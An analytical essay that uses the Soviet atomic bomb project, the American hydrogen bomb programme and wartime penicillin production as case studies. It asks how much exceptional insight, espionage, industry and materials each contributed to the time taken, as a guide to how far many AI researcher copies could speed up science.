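In August 1945, when Joseph Stalin ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb, Soviet physicists already had many of the answers that even a team of geniuses would have needed years to find. Spies had supplied a description of the American plutonium bomb. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had proved that atomic bombs worked, and the physicists knew which ways of making the explosive material had succeeded. The Soviet Union still took four years to test its first bomb. The project is the nearest thing in history to an experiment with unlimited genius, because the Soviet Union had the design from the start and had to find, make or build nearly everything else.

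An atomic bomb needs either plutonium or enriched uranium. Reactors make plutonium from uranium, and enrichment plants produce enriched uranium by separating a rare form of the metal from the common one. Both routes require uranium ore and large factories.

### What the spies sent, and when

Soviet physicists began studying nuclear chain reactions in 1939 and largely stopped when Germany invaded in June 1941. A few months later, a Soviet agent in London obtained the findings of the MAUD committee, a group of British physicists who had concluded that a bomb was possible within a few years. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Toby Ord, 2022) dates this leak to September 1941, about when American scientists received the same findings, while the historian David Holloway, author of *Stalin and the Bomb*, dates it to October. Soviet leaders did nothing with the report for almost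 a year because, Holloway says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the German army was advancing on Moscow and Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap.

Stalin approved a small research project on 28 September 1942, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov took charge of it. Kurchatov read more than 200 intelligence reports before his laboratory opened in April 1943, according to Pavel Oleynikov's *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (2000). Ord cites a Soviet estimate that the spies eventually delivered 10,000 typed pages. The Soviets learned from the reports in March 1943 that plutonium could be used in a bomb. In June 1945, Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, gave them a detailed description of one.

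The project still remained tiny. Holloway estimates that it employed about 1,000 people or fewer in early 1945. That May, Kurchatov and Beria asked for only 400 more. For almost three years, the Soviet Union had excellent information but too few people and too little uranium to do much with it.

The Soviet Union expanded its bomb project after Hiroshima. On 12 August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had made the bomb, and on 20 August Stalin signed a decree making a Soviet bomb the country's first priority. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to spare no expense. Yulii Khariton, who led the new weapons laboratory, told The Independent that his colleagues had been working on their own design but decided to copy the American one first because it had already been tested successfully. The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic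 Bomb* calls the first Soviet reactor and bomb almost exact copies of the American ones.

Kurchatov, who had the design from spies, at first promised a bomb in 1947. The first experimental reactor started on 25 December 1946, the first plutonium production reactor started on 10 June 1948, and the bomb test took place on 29 August 1949, about two years later than he had promised.

The table compares these dates with the American ones. It counts the American programme from September 1942, when General Leslie Groves took command. *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (2023), by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, uses the same start date.

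| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the full-scale programme | September 1942 | 20 August 1945 |
| First reactor | 2 December 1942 | 25 December 1946 |
| First test | 16 July 1945 | 29 August 1949 |
| Start to test | 2 years 10 months | 4 years |
| First reactor to test | 2 years 7 months | 2 years 8 months |

The total depends on the starting date. The historian Michael Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* gives the American project three and a half years, which leaves a gap of only six months. The last row, from first reactor to first test, does not depend on that date. The Americans had to invent the plutonium bomb during this period, while the Soviets already had a description of it, yet the Soviets took three weeks longer. The design probably saved little time at this stage, since neither country could test a plutonium bomb before its reactors had produced the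 plutonium, and the ruined Soviet economy probably delayed the project by as much as the design sped it up.

### Where the four years went

In August 1945 the Soviet leadership did not know where it would get uranium. Nobody had seriously prospected for it, and Gordin reports that an Allied trust run by Groves controlled 97% of the world's known supply. That May, Kurchatov's laboratory had seven tons of uranium oxide, but the first reactor would need 46 tons of uranium and the production reactor would need 150.

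The first large supply of uranium came from Germany. About 40 Soviet atomic scientists went there in the spring of 1945 to look for equipment, documents, people and uranium. Kurchatov's laboratory had fewer than 100 staff, so Oleynikov thinks work in Moscow almost stopped for two months. Khariton and a colleague, Isaak Kikoin, learned that a company had hidden a large stock of uranium in a town called Neustadt. The Soviet zone had about ten Neustadts, and in the last one they searched, they found more than 100 tons in barrels at a tannery. The search teams brought back about 300 tons of uranium compounds, enough to start both reactors. American troops had removed another 1,000 tons from territory that was about to become part of the Soviet zone.

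Kurchatov thought the German uranium had saved the project a year. Some of the best Soviet physicists had spent weeks searching warehouses for it, which may have been the most useful thing they could have done. Longer-term supplies came from new mines in Central Asia and from the Erzgebirge, a mountain range in eastern Germany where the Soviets found large deposits in 1946.

The uranium also had to be extremely pure, and stolen documents could not have warned the Soviets about one source of contamination. In November 1946, a month before the first reactor started, workers at the Elektrostal plant near Moscow found an impurity at nearly 100 times the permitted level. They suspected the German chemicals and the equipment. Nikolaus Riehl, the German chemist who advised the plant, eventually remembered that his old company had stored its uranium in a shed that had previously held a chemical containing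 the impurity. Soviet officers had swept the uranium off the floor along with the dirt.

Other supplies were just as short. Soviet industry could not yet make a metal that the uranium plant used, so for ten months aircraft brought it from a German factory. Before the German equipment arrived, laboratories borrowed even simple electrical meters from one another for a day or two at a time. Oleynikov says that nearly all the electronic components the Soviet Union used in the five years after 1945 came from Germany.

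The enrichment plant is the best example of blueprints not being enough. Soviet intelligence had obtained those of the American plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, but the Soviet version, which began operating in 1948 with 6,200 machines, at first produced nothing usable. Workers replaced almost 5,000 leaking compressors, and specialists, including Germans, spent more than a month at the plant looking for the faults. According to Holloway, the country had no highly enriched uranium until 1951, which is one reason its first bomb used plutonium.

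Official figures for 1951, two years after the test, put the workforce at more than 600,000:

- About 200,000 people mined uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly in East Germany.
- More than 100,000 prospected for it and mined it in the Soviet Union.
- More than 200,000 worked in construction.
- About 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory and the plants that made plutonium and enriched uranium.

So roughly five in six were miners, prospectors or builders, and many of them were forced to do the work. A 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books describes how prisoners worked the Central Asian mines and constructed the building for the production reactor. It quotes Holloway's finding that very few of the miners were freed, even after completing their sentences.

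American forecasters disagreed about how long the Soviets would need to build a bomb. In September 1945 Groves allowed them three years for the science and five for the industry, or seven to ten years in total at a normal peacetime pace, and he later told the Senate that it might take twenty. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated in 1946 that another country could do it in five years. Gordin argues that Groves was right about the obstacles, because uranium, industry and logistics delayed the Soviets more than physics did. Groves wrongly assumed that no government could push a devastated economy so hard. Stalin took factories from occupied countries, starved civilian industry of resources and used forced labour. The waiting time in a project can therefore be shortened, but in this case much of the reduction came from coercion and money.

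### How much time espionage saved

Kurchatov wrote to a senior official that the stolen material let his scientists "bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem", in a letter quoted by the Carnegie Corporation (1995). The same article gives Holloway's view that the secrets saved months or even years. In his 2018 interview, Holloway said only that the project would have gone more slowly without them, citing the strong community of physicists the Soviet Union had built up before the war. Two of these physicists, Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich, had calculated in 1941, without help from spies, that a bomb would need only kilograms of explosive material.

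Ord reports that spying is usually estimated to have saved the Soviets one to two years. The historian Richard Rhodes favours two, mainly because spies revealed the plutonium route in March 1943, and the Soviets would otherwise have learned of it from the Smyth Report in August 1945. Barak's summary of Rhodes gives more weight to details about reactors and the bomb's design, some of which the Smyth Report left out.

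The argument from the plutonium route probably gives too high a figure. Knowing about plutonium 29 months early saves 29 months only if the project can act on the knowledge at once. Kurchatov started designing a reactor in 1943, but he could not have run one before he had the uranium, most of which arrived in 1945. If he had first read about plutonium in the Smyth Report, he would still have had 16 months to design the reactor before the date it actually started. The information about the bomb itself is harder to dismiss, because Khariton's laboratory would otherwise have had to discover much of it by experiment.

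Soviet scientists also spent time checking the American work. Kurchatov could not tell most of his staff that he had American documents, so they repeated much of the work. Some believed that another secret Soviet group was studying the same problems and sending its results, and Kurchatov gained a reputation for remarkable scientific intuition. Khariton knew where the description of the bomb came from, but he and his colleagues checked all of it because Fuchs might have been wrong or the Americans might have planted the description. They also had strong personal reasons to be careful. A story went round that Beria had listed the punishment each scientist would receive if the test failed. Holloway doubts that the list existed but thinks the story shows how the scientists understood their position.

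Russians argued bitterly in the 1990s about who deserved credit for the bomb. Khariton and Smirnov, in *The Khariton version* (1993), rejected the claim that intelligence officers, not physicists, had produced it. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), saw behind the quarrel the larger question of whether Russia could advance only by borrowing or stealing from the West. The two sides could agree on every date and still disagree about credit, so their dispute does little to narrow the estimates.

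If espionage saved one to two years, the crash programme would otherwise have taken five or six years. The stolen design therefore shortened the schedule by a fifth to a third, making the project 1.25 to 1.5 times as fast. This is roughly the speedup expected under Amdahl's law if working out the design would have taken a fifth to a third of the project's time and everything else stayed the same.

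A million first-rate minds might have helped more than the spies' documents did. The documents covered problems that American scientists had faced, but a Soviet engineer couldn't use them to get advice on a new problem, such as a leaking compressor. Cleverer people might have traced the impurity or repaired the enrichment plant in days, and planned the search for ore better. The 1.25 to 1.5 figure measures only the value of a finished design, and AI copies would offer more than that.

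### The German specialists

The Soviet Union also recruited scientists directly. The CIA's declassified assessment *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program* says that the Soviets took many German nuclear scientists and technicians in 1945 and 1946, some against their will, because the Soviet Union lacked the people and facilities for an adequate programme of its own. Holloway puts the number at about 200. The group included Gustav Hertz, a Nobel laureate in physics. German scientists did not design the bomb, and security rules kept them away from most of the work on it.

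Riehl's group mattered most for the first test. He had been chief scientist of the Auer company, Germany's main producer of uranium, and he spoke fluent Russian because he was born in St Petersburg. In May 1945, two Soviet physicists in secret-police uniform asked him to come to Berlin for a few days of discussions, and he spent the next ten years in the Soviet Union. Nobody in the Soviet Union had produced uranium on the scale required, so his team set up the Elektrostal plant with methods and equipment from Germany.

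The German process was too slow. Riehl read about a better one in a Russian translation of the Smyth Report, and two of his colleagues had it ready to run by June 1946, ten months after the Americans published the report. Ord thinks the report was of little use to the Soviets because their spies had already told them most of its contents. That may be true of Kurchatov, but people without access to the stolen papers could read the published report.

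Riehl had only 14 German specialists at Elektrostal, in a plant that employed nearly 10,000 people by 1950. After the 1949 test, the government made him a Hero of Socialist Labour, one of its highest honours. This is good evidence that a few experts can be very valuable when nobody else knows how to do an essential job. It also suggests that their value can fall quickly, because by 1950 the plant ran smoothly and no longer needed them.

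Oleynikov concludes that German resources, including ore, factories and instruments as well as people, saved the Soviet Union up to five years. He measures this against an American forecast that the Soviets would need ten years. That forecast was a guess, so five years is a loose upper limit. The saving also overlaps with the two years that Rhodes credits to espionage, because a project waiting for uranium can work on its design in the meantime. Losing both advantages would therefore have delayed the bomb by less than the sum of the two.

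### The centrifuge that came too late

Another German group found a far better way to enrich uranium, but its work contributed nothing to the first bomb. Soviet physicists had first favoured centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate the two forms of uranium by weight. Fritz Lange, a German émigré, had experimented with one in 1940. After Kurchatov reviewed the intelligence from America in 1942, the Soviets turned to gaseous diffusion, the method the Americans later used at Oak Ridge. In this case the stolen information led the Soviets to copy an expensive method and neglect the centrifuge, which was better.

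The physicist Max Steenbeck revived the idea of enriching uranium with centrifuges at a laboratory on the Black Sea. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian-trained scientist, joined him from a prisoner-of-war camp in 1946 and ran the experiments, which began late that year. On 1 March 1948 Steenbeck returned from Moscow with orders to show a successful separation by 1 April or close the project. The group succeeded on 21 March. Work on a production model moved to a Leningrad factory in 1952. Engineers built the first prototype plant in 1957, eight years after the first Soviet bomb, and a full-scale plant only in the 1960s.

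Ord estimates that centrifuges were about 50 times as efficient as the other methods, and he thinks they could have worked during the war. The improvements they needed were fairly small and relied on existing engineering, but the American and Soviet teams had settled on a basic design too early and then only adjusted it. Separating uranium took about 60% of the American budget, so a cleverer choice in 1942 could have saved a huge amount of labour.

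This supports the argument about AI. Steenbeck's team never had more than about 100 people, and it went from its first experiments to a convincing demonstration in about 15 months. A large population of AI researchers could have explored many designs at the same time, including those the wartime teams gave up. They would have had no reason to copy Oak Ridge merely because it worked. Cheap enrichment would also have eased the Soviet uranium shortage, since a first uranium bomb needed much less raw material than the two reactors did.

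Gordin notes that no country has built its first bomb faster than the United States did, even though later programmes had access to the published physics and some had centrifuges based on Steenbeck and Zippe's work. But most of those countries had less money and urgency, so their schedules don't show how fast a determined government could have built one.

The Soviet diffusion plant gives a rough idea of how much time a perfect centrifuge design could have saved. The plant had top priority and American blueprints, and it took about three years from Stalin's decree to begin operating. If Steenbeck had handed over a perfect centrifuge design in 1945, a plant built on the same schedule would have opened in 1948. If it had worked at once, the first Soviet test might have come about a year earlier. Saving more time would have required a plant that Soviet industry, which still had to import wire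 from Berlin, could build much faster.

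## The hydrogen bomb, a project that lacked an idea

In 1945 Soviet physicists had a bomb design but lacked the uranium and factories to build it. Five years later, the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos had test sites, reactors to supply it and an order from the president to develop a hydrogen bomb, but nobody knew how to make one. American physicists had been discussing such a weapon since 1942. Early in 1951 two of them found a workable concept, and Los Alamos tested it about twenty months later. Among weapons projects, this is the strongest case for the value of insight. But the delay before 1951 also had other causes, and the people involved never agreed on how much each one mattered.

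### Nine years without a workable concept

A hydrogen bomb gets energy from fusion and needs a fission bomb, the kind used in 1945, to set it off. Enrico Fermi suggested the idea to his fellow physicist Edward Teller after a lunch in New York in 1941, according to the historian Anne Fitzpatrick in *Teller's Technical Nemeses*. Teller, Hans Bethe, Robert Oppenheimer and others studied it in the summer of 1942. Los Alamos opened the next spring with Oppenheimer as director. A few groups there continued the work, but the fission bomb had priority.

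John von Neumann arranged the first large calculation for the hydrogen bomb. He had learned about ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, after a chance meeting with Herman Goldstine, who helped develop it, and he told Los Alamos about the machine early in 1945 (*Trinity by the Numbers*, 2021). The Army had ordered ENIAC for ballistics, but its first job, in December 1945, was to test whether a fusion weapon was feasible. The problem filled a million punched cards and used 95% of ENIAC's control capacity. Even so, the programmers had to leave out several important effects, and the results did not show whether the weapon would work.

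Most of the scientists then went home. The theoretical division at Los Alamos shrank from over thirty scientists to eight in 1946, Bethe recalled in *Comments on The History of the H-Bomb*, an article he wrote in 1954 and published in 1982. The division's monthly reports suggest that about half its work between 1946 and 1949 still concerned fusion weapons. Teller proposed two alternative designs, but one seemed impractical and the other made only minor use of fusion. By December 1949 the division had almost finished preparing a full calculation of the main concept, but no available computer could run it.

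The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, made the hydrogen bomb urgent. On 31 January 1950 President Truman ordered work on it to go ahead. Bethe said that there was then "really no clear technical program that could be followed" (*Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, the 1954 hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance).

The prospects soon got worse. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam checked the main concept by hand on his own initiative, with help from his colleague C. J. Everett. They found that the 1946 calculations by Teller's group were wrong and that the weapon would need an extraordinary amount of a scarce material. Ulam and Fermi found further problems that summer. Teller spent the following autumn proposing complicated ways to save the concept, but none looked promising.

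In January or February 1951 (accounts differ), Ulam took a new idea to Teller, who improved it. They set it out in a report on 9 March, and Teller worked out a second essential part within a month. In June the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, who had opposed an all-out programme in 1949, supported the new concept with more money than Los Alamos had asked for. The laboratory finished the theoretical design in June 1952 and held the test on 1 November, exactly on schedule.

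Teller had left in September 1951 after disagreements over the schedule and who should run the project. Richard Garwin, a young physicist who helped design the test device, thought the test would have come later if Teller had stayed, because Teller could not stop adding new ideas. Chadwick (2026), in *The spark of the Super*, quotes this judgement and agrees that the laboratory was right not to put Teller in charge of the engineering.

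### How much of the delay was a wait for the idea

In 1953 a congressional committee asked leading scientists how much time the country had lost. Fitzpatrick reports their answers in the *Conclusion* of her dissertation on the programme. Teller said four years and five months, from September 1945 until Truman's order took effect. The physicist John Wheeler also thought the project could have been four years further ahead. Von Neumann said work had resumed in 1950 almost exactly where it had stopped in 1946. Norris Bradbury, who had succeeded Oppenheimer as director, replied that progress would have been impossible without the computers that became available in 1951.

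Teller went further at the 1954 hearing, saying that if Fermi, Bethe and the other leading physicists had stayed on the problem after the war, one of them would probably have had "the same brilliant idea or another one much sooner", and the bomb could have been ready in 1947. Gorelik (2020), in *“Different minds” in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story*, contrasts this with Bethe's testimony that the discovery was a stroke of genius that nobody could have planned.

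Bethe argued that a successful programme needed four things. His account gives a rough date for each.

| Requirement | When Los Alamos had it |
|---|---|
| A workable idea | March to April 1951 |
| Enough capable people | The theoretical division grew from 22 scientists to 35 during 1950 |
| Efficient fission bombs that designers could adapt | 1950 or 1951 |
| Fast computers | 1951 and early 1952 |

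The idea thus came at about the same time as everything else the bomb needed. Bethe concluded that there had been no "three lost years" between 1946 and 1949, and that if somebody had thought of the idea earlier, turning it into a bomb would have taken longer.

Neither man was a neutral witness. Bethe wrote in anger at the treatment of Oppenheimer, and Teller had campaigned for a second laboratory to compete with Los Alamos. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) explains that if Teller was right, Oppenheimer and his allies had wasted an American lead, but if Bethe was right, they had sensibly declined to back a scheme that would have failed.

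The project was most clearly waiting for an idea during the thirteen months between Truman's order and the March 1951 report, when it had priority and money but no workable concept. If the concept had existed on the day of the order, and the rest had taken the same twenty months, the test would have come around the end of September 1951. Bethe would probably have called even that date optimistic, because the fission bombs were not ready. By Teller's account, the idea could have saved about five years.

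The project took a little over ten years from the summer of 1942 to the test. It would have been 1.1 times as fast if the idea had come thirteen months earlier, and about twice as fast if the test had taken place in 1947. Even on Teller's account, the gain is no bigger than that, because the fission bomb wasn't ready until 1945.

These ratios are based on the assumption that the idea would have come eventually, which was not assured in this project. A faster factory or a bigger staff would only have made the old concept fail sooner. Bethe compared the surprise of the new concept to that of the discovery of fission, and thought that no amount of work on the old one would have led to it.

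The programme had low priority partly because nobody had a good idea for how to build the bomb. Oppenheimer testified that the advisers would never have opposed the programme in 1949 if anyone had shown them the 1951 proposal. A convincing concept in 1946 might have attracted staff and money. But the Soviet Union had no atomic bomb then, and the American armed forces were not asking for a hydrogen bomb, so the government might still have waited.

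Fitzpatrick objects to asking why the hydrogen bomb took so long. She says historians such as Richard Rhodes and Chuck Hansen assume there was a delay and blame it on Teller's devotion to his first concept, though nobody can prove he was the main obstacle. Ten years seems slow mainly by comparison with the fission bomb, which had more people, a wartime deadline and, in her view, easier physics. Her objection is a good reason to distrust any exact figure for lost time, including Teller's.

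### What von Neumann and the computers contributed

Fitzpatrick's writings differ on how much computers mattered. In her article, she names the lack of computing power as the main reason the weapon took so long, but in her dissertation she denies that it slowed the programme as a whole. She notes there that Soviet scientists tested a fusion device in 1953 after teams of people had done the calculations by hand. However, that device used a different and more limited concept, and the Soviets were using computers more by the time they tested their later device.

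Von Neumann estimated that calculating the old concept by hand would take 100 people four years. Los Alamos never hired such a team, even after 1950. A team working 100 times faster would have needed about two weeks, and the laboratory could have learned in 1946 that it needed another idea.

Bethe saw no reason to think another idea would have followed. But Gorelik points out that in both countries the new concept came only after scientists had given up the old one. The Americans began to lose faith in the old concept in 1950 and had the new one in early 1951. The Soviets dropped the old concept at the end of 1953, and their first record of the new one dates from January 1954. Two cases can't prove much, but they suggest that quickly showing an idea to be wrong can help scientists find the right one sooner. This is the best evidence from the project that faster thinking would have saved time.

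The new concept was also easier to calculate, which partly solved the computer shortage. Nobody ran a full calculation of the old concept on a computer until the late 1960s. Los Alamos still needed every machine it could find. Its own computer, MANIAC, was meant to be a copy of the one von Neumann was building in Princeton, and both were years late. Kenneth Ford, who worked on the calculations as a graduate student, describes in the National Security Archive's *New Memoir by Participant in U.S. H-Bomb Program* (2015) how his group used a government computer in Washington and another still on the factory floor in Philadelphia. According to Bethe, the new machines did in days what would have taken weeks on ENIAC and months with the methods of 1947.

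Von Neumann also helped develop the Monte Carlo method, which uses random sampling to solve problems too hard to calculate directly. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Ulam described the idea to him in 1946, and ENIAC ran the first such calculation in 1947. By the 1950s scientists were using the method in the hydrogen bomb programme.

Yet von Neumann did not find the missing concept. In 1946 he and the spy Klaus Fuchs filed a patent containing one of its main elements. He, Fermi and Bethe remained consultants to the project, but for almost five years none of them saw how to use that element. They worked on the problem only part of the time, so a thousand full-time von Neumanns might have succeeded. Still, their failure shows that someone as able as von Neumann can have part of an answer for years without recognising it.

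Ulam, by contrast, found his part of the answer while studying fission weapons. AI copies working on many related problems might make such chance discoveries more common, unless they all shared Teller's confidence in the old concept.

### How replaceable Teller and Ulam were

In 1952 Bethe wrote that Teller was the only scientist in the United States who could have made the discovery. Within about six years, the Soviet Union and Britain had arrived at the same idea. The Soviet Union tested it on 22 November 1955, three years after the American test. Britain decided to develop a hydrogen bomb in July 1954 and tested one successfully in November 1957.

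The Soviet case is better documented. A group under Yakov Zeldovich had worked on fusion since 1946, and in 1948 the young physicist Andrei Sakharov proposed the design that the Soviets tested in 1953. The first Soviet record of the concept that Teller and Ulam had found is a short memo by Zeldovich and Sakharov. The Soviets tested the concept 22 months after the memo, almost the same interval as in the United States. Wellerstein and Geist report that even people on the project could not say for certain who had thought of it.

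The Soviets may have had help. Fuchs sent them a report in 1948 that included the element from his patent. Zeldovich saw no use for it, and Gorelik says Lavrenty Beria, who ran the nuclear project, refused to let Sakharov's group see the spy reports. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) argues that if any hydrogen bomb secrets did leak, the people who insisted on testing so early were to blame. But Wellerstein and Geist found nothing in the declassified Soviet papers suggesting that Soviet scientists knew how the American design worked. Even after developing their own version, the scientists were unsure whether the American bombs used the same principle.

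Information may also have passed from the Soviet Union to the United States. *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (De Geer, 2018) repeats a claim by Arnold Kramish, who worked on American intelligence about the Soviet programme, that he told Ulam about some Soviet experiments shortly before early 1951. Kramish believed that these experiments prompted Ulam's idea. De Geer thinks that both countries already had the main elements, and that Teller and Sakharov delayed the breakthrough because each was attached to his own earlier design.

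American scientists have also disagreed about credit. When Chadwick averaged the opinions of people who had worked on the project, Teller got 64% of the credit and Ulam 36%, but some people gave it all to one man or the other. Chadwick would also credit Fermi and two less famous colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Frederic de Hoffmann. Teller wrote in 1955 that he was getting "certainly too much credit and perhaps too much blame", according to Time's *The Work of Many Men*.

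The evidence therefore favours Teller's modest view of the discovery over Bethe's. Another team of excellent physicists could make the same discovery as Teller and Ulam, and a Soviet team did so about three years later. But the Soviet team had the large advantage of knowing, as the world did from November 1952, that a hydrogen bomb was possible.

### Why the idea paid off so quickly

The last stage took only twenty months because much of the groundwork had been done. The wartime plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge were producing material for fission bombs. Los Alamos had improved those bombs in Pacific tests in 1948 and soon began planning its 1951 series there. By early 1952, more than half of its development work concerned fusion weapons. If someone had thought of the same concept in 1942, they could not have built the bomb until all of this was in place.

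The test required large amounts of liquid hydrogen, which industry could not yet supply. Engineers built the capacity in time, and *The Untold Story of Building the First Megaton Thermonuclear Fusion Device* (Morgan, 2026) traces the industrial use of liquid hydrogen to this effort. But the device they tested was an experimental installation that no aircraft could carry as a weapon.

A more practical version needed a different material, which no American plant produced in quantity. The Commission did not order Oak Ridge to start designing a plant to make it until 1951, and Fermi warned that the shortage would delay a test by two years. Los Alamos tested that version in the spring of 1954, three years after the breakthrough and almost a year and a half after the first test.

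## Penicillin, a thousand chemists and the fermentation plants

During the Second World War, Britain and the United States tried to make penicillin in two ways. About a thousand chemists, some of them among the best alive, tried to build the molecule from simpler chemicals. Microbiologists and engineers tried to get more of it from the mould that produces it. By the Normandy landings in June 1944, the Allied armies were getting their penicillin from the mould, and the chemists had made only traces. Both groups worked for the same governments at the same time, so the case allows an unusually direct comparison between exceptional scientists and industrial know-how.

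### Why nobody used penicillin for eleven years

Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, came back from holiday on 3 September 1928 and found that a mould had cleared the bacteria around it in a dish. He published the discovery in June 1929 and mentioned medical uses only in passing. A team at Oxford under Howard Florey took up penicillin in 1939 and showed the next year that it protected mice from a deadly infection. The American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin* describes the team's first patient, a policeman who had scratched his face while pruning roses. He improved within days of his first injection in February 1941, but the supply ran out and he died.

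Chemistry caused part of the delay. Fleming's assistants tried to isolate penicillin, but it broke down so easily that they got only crude solutions. Harold Raistrick, a professor of biochemistry in London, also failed to purify it. Fleming was not a biochemist (Sampat 2015, *Intellectual property rights and pharmaceuticals*) and could not make it pure enough for a proper test. At Oxford, Norman Heatley solved the problem by drawing the penicillin out of the mould's broth into a solvent and then back into water. A good laboratory could probably have done the same in 1929.

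The most important test, giving penicillin to infected animals, did not require the pure drug. Crude extract was enough to protect the Oxford team's mice. Fleming checked that his mould broth did not harm rabbits, but Short (2021), in *Antibacterial Warfare*, notes that Fleming's 1929 paper reports no experiment on infected animals.

Few people were interested enough to try. Mailer and Mason say in *Penicillin* that Raistrick could not interest other scientists in a common mould as a medicine, and that from 1935 the sulfonamides, an earlier class of antibacterial drugs, drew attention away from it. In 1930 some of Fleming's mould reached Charles Thom, the US Department of Agriculture's expert on moulds. Thom gave samples to colleagues, one of whom repeated and extended Fleming's findings, but the work went no further.

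Lack of interest probably explains most of the eleven-year delay. Once a team with a biochemist and some money took penicillin seriously, it got its result in mice in little more than a year. This supports Amodei's belief that scientists could have made many important discoveries years earlier. If a large population of AI researchers had followed up every odd result in the journals of 1929, one of them would probably have asked for a mouse experiment by 1930. But the Oxford team was also lucky that its extract contained nothing very poisonous and that it chose mice over guinea pigs, which react badly to penicillin.

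### The attempt to make penicillin without the mould

Florey could not persuade British companies to produce penicillin on a large scale, so in July 1941 he and Heatley went to the United States. American officials eventually backed both fermentation and chemical synthesis. The mould produced very little penicillin, and what it did produce was full of impurities. Short reports that a pound of pure penicillin still cost about $45,000 to make in April 1944. Chemists had already synthesised sulfonamides, and they expected to synthesise penicillin soon enough to be useful.

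The usual figure of at least a thousand chemists comes from John Sheehan, who had worked at Merck, one of the drug companies involved. According to the University of Michigan's *UM Does Big Things*, they worked in 39 laboratories. Mailer and Mason say all 39 had started by 1941, which seems too early for a programme of that size. According to Swann's *The Search for Synthetic Penicillin during World War II* (1983), the American government drew up its contracts, with nine companies and two universities, only at the end of 1943. The thousand chemists therefore probably did not spend the whole war on the problem.

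The group's quality is easier to establish. Ernst Chain of the Oxford team, Robert Robinson, Vincent du Vigneaud, Dorothy Hodgkin and Robert Woodward all worked on the chemistry of penicillin and won Nobel Prizes between 1945 and 1965. Few projects have come closer to the standard Amodei sets for each AI copy.

The chemists first had to find out what penicillin was. Early papers wrongly reported that it contained no sulphur. Swann notes that the Oxford chemists got a positive test for sulphur but still left it out of their formulas, perhaps because of those papers. British and American laboratories were also producing slightly different penicillins, which made their results hard to compare.

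In late 1943 Chain and his colleague Edward Abraham proposed that the penicillin molecule contained a beta-lactam, a strained ring of four atoms that breaks easily. This would explain why penicillin was so hard to handle. Merck's chemists could not confirm the proposal, and Robinson, one of Britain's leading organic chemists, preferred a structure without the ring. In 1945 Hodgkin showed that the ring was there by passing X-rays through penicillin crystals and working out the positions of the atoms from the resulting pattern. To begin, she needed pure crystals, which chemists at the drug company Squibb had made in 1943.

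Other chemists tried to make penicillin before they knew its structure. In January 1944 Merck combined a fragment of the natural molecule with another compound and got a product that killed bacteria. An Oxford group did much the same two months later. Both products contained a trace of real penicillin, but nobody could raise the yield to a useful level. Du Vigneaud's team took until 1946 to isolate some of the synthetic penicillin and prove its identity, which Time reported in *Man-Made Penicillin*. By then the American government had withdrawn its support.

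Most chemists gave up, but Sheehan took up the problem again in 1948, after moving to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He believed the wartime chemists had failed because the reactions they needed did not exist yet. Using the old methods, he said, was like "placing an anvil on top of a house of cards". He worked for nine years with almost no competitors. Organic Syntheses, a chemistry publication, credits him with three new ways of making beta-lactams and with carbodiimide coupling, a gentle way of joining parts of a molecule. In 1957 his group completed the first full synthesis of a penicillin. *John Clark Sheehan* (Corey and Roberts, 1995) ranks the problem among the hardest in twentieth-century synthetic chemistry.

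### Getting more from the mould

Florey and Heatley reached the Department of Agriculture's laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, on 14 July 1941, and work began the next day, according to the USDA Agricultural Research Service's *Penicillin*. Within weeks Andrew Moyer, a researcher there, had raised the penicillin yield by feeding the mould a different sugar. He then added corn-steep liquor, a by-product of starch-making, and the yield rose tenfold. The laboratory was looking for a use for the liquor and tried it in almost all its fermentation work.

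The Oxford team had grown its mould on the surface of broth, in vessels that included bedpans and milk churns. In a deep tank that is stirred and supplied with air, mould can grow throughout the liquid. But Fleming's strain made only traces of penicillin that way, so the Peoria staff began testing others. The US Army collected several thousand samples from around the world, according to the USDA Agricultural Research Service's *The Enduring Mystery of “Moldy Mary”*. The best strain came from a melon at a Peoria market in 1943, and nobody is sure who found it. Scientists elsewhere then used X-rays and ultraviolet light to produce mutants that made even more penicillin.

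Drug companies had to make the process work in a factory. The corn-steep liquor foamed badly when they bubbled air through it, until Squibb found an additive that prevented the foaming. The tanks needed new stirring and cooling systems, and purification could destroy two-thirds of the penicillin. Pfizer built a 7,000-gallon tank in the autumn of 1943 and opened the first large deep-tank plant, in Brooklyn, on 1 March 1944. The government examined more than 175 companies, chose 21 to produce penicillin and gave them top priority for building materials.

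Peoria and Pfizer could move this quickly because of earlier work outside medicine. *Innovators, deep fermentation and antibiotics* (Bud, 2011) describes how a small network of American and European chemists spent two decades learning to use moulds to make citric acid and gluconic acid, an industrial cleaner. The field had low status, and its American centres were far from places like Harvard. Much of what its members knew was unpatented. After the war, Britain's Glaxo paid Merck half a million pounds over ten years, and Merck's own investigation found that the money was for unpatented know-how.

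Expertise was not enough without government support. Konrad Bernhauer, a chemist in Prague and an active Nazi, was at the centre of the pre-war network and later chaired Germany's penicillin committee. German leaders gave the work little priority until the end of the war, and Short reports that very little injectable penicillin was available there in October 1944. In occupied France, *The Discovery of Penicillin* (Gaynes, 2017) reports, scientists at the Pasteur Institute and the company Rhône-Poulenc made enough for about 30 patients.

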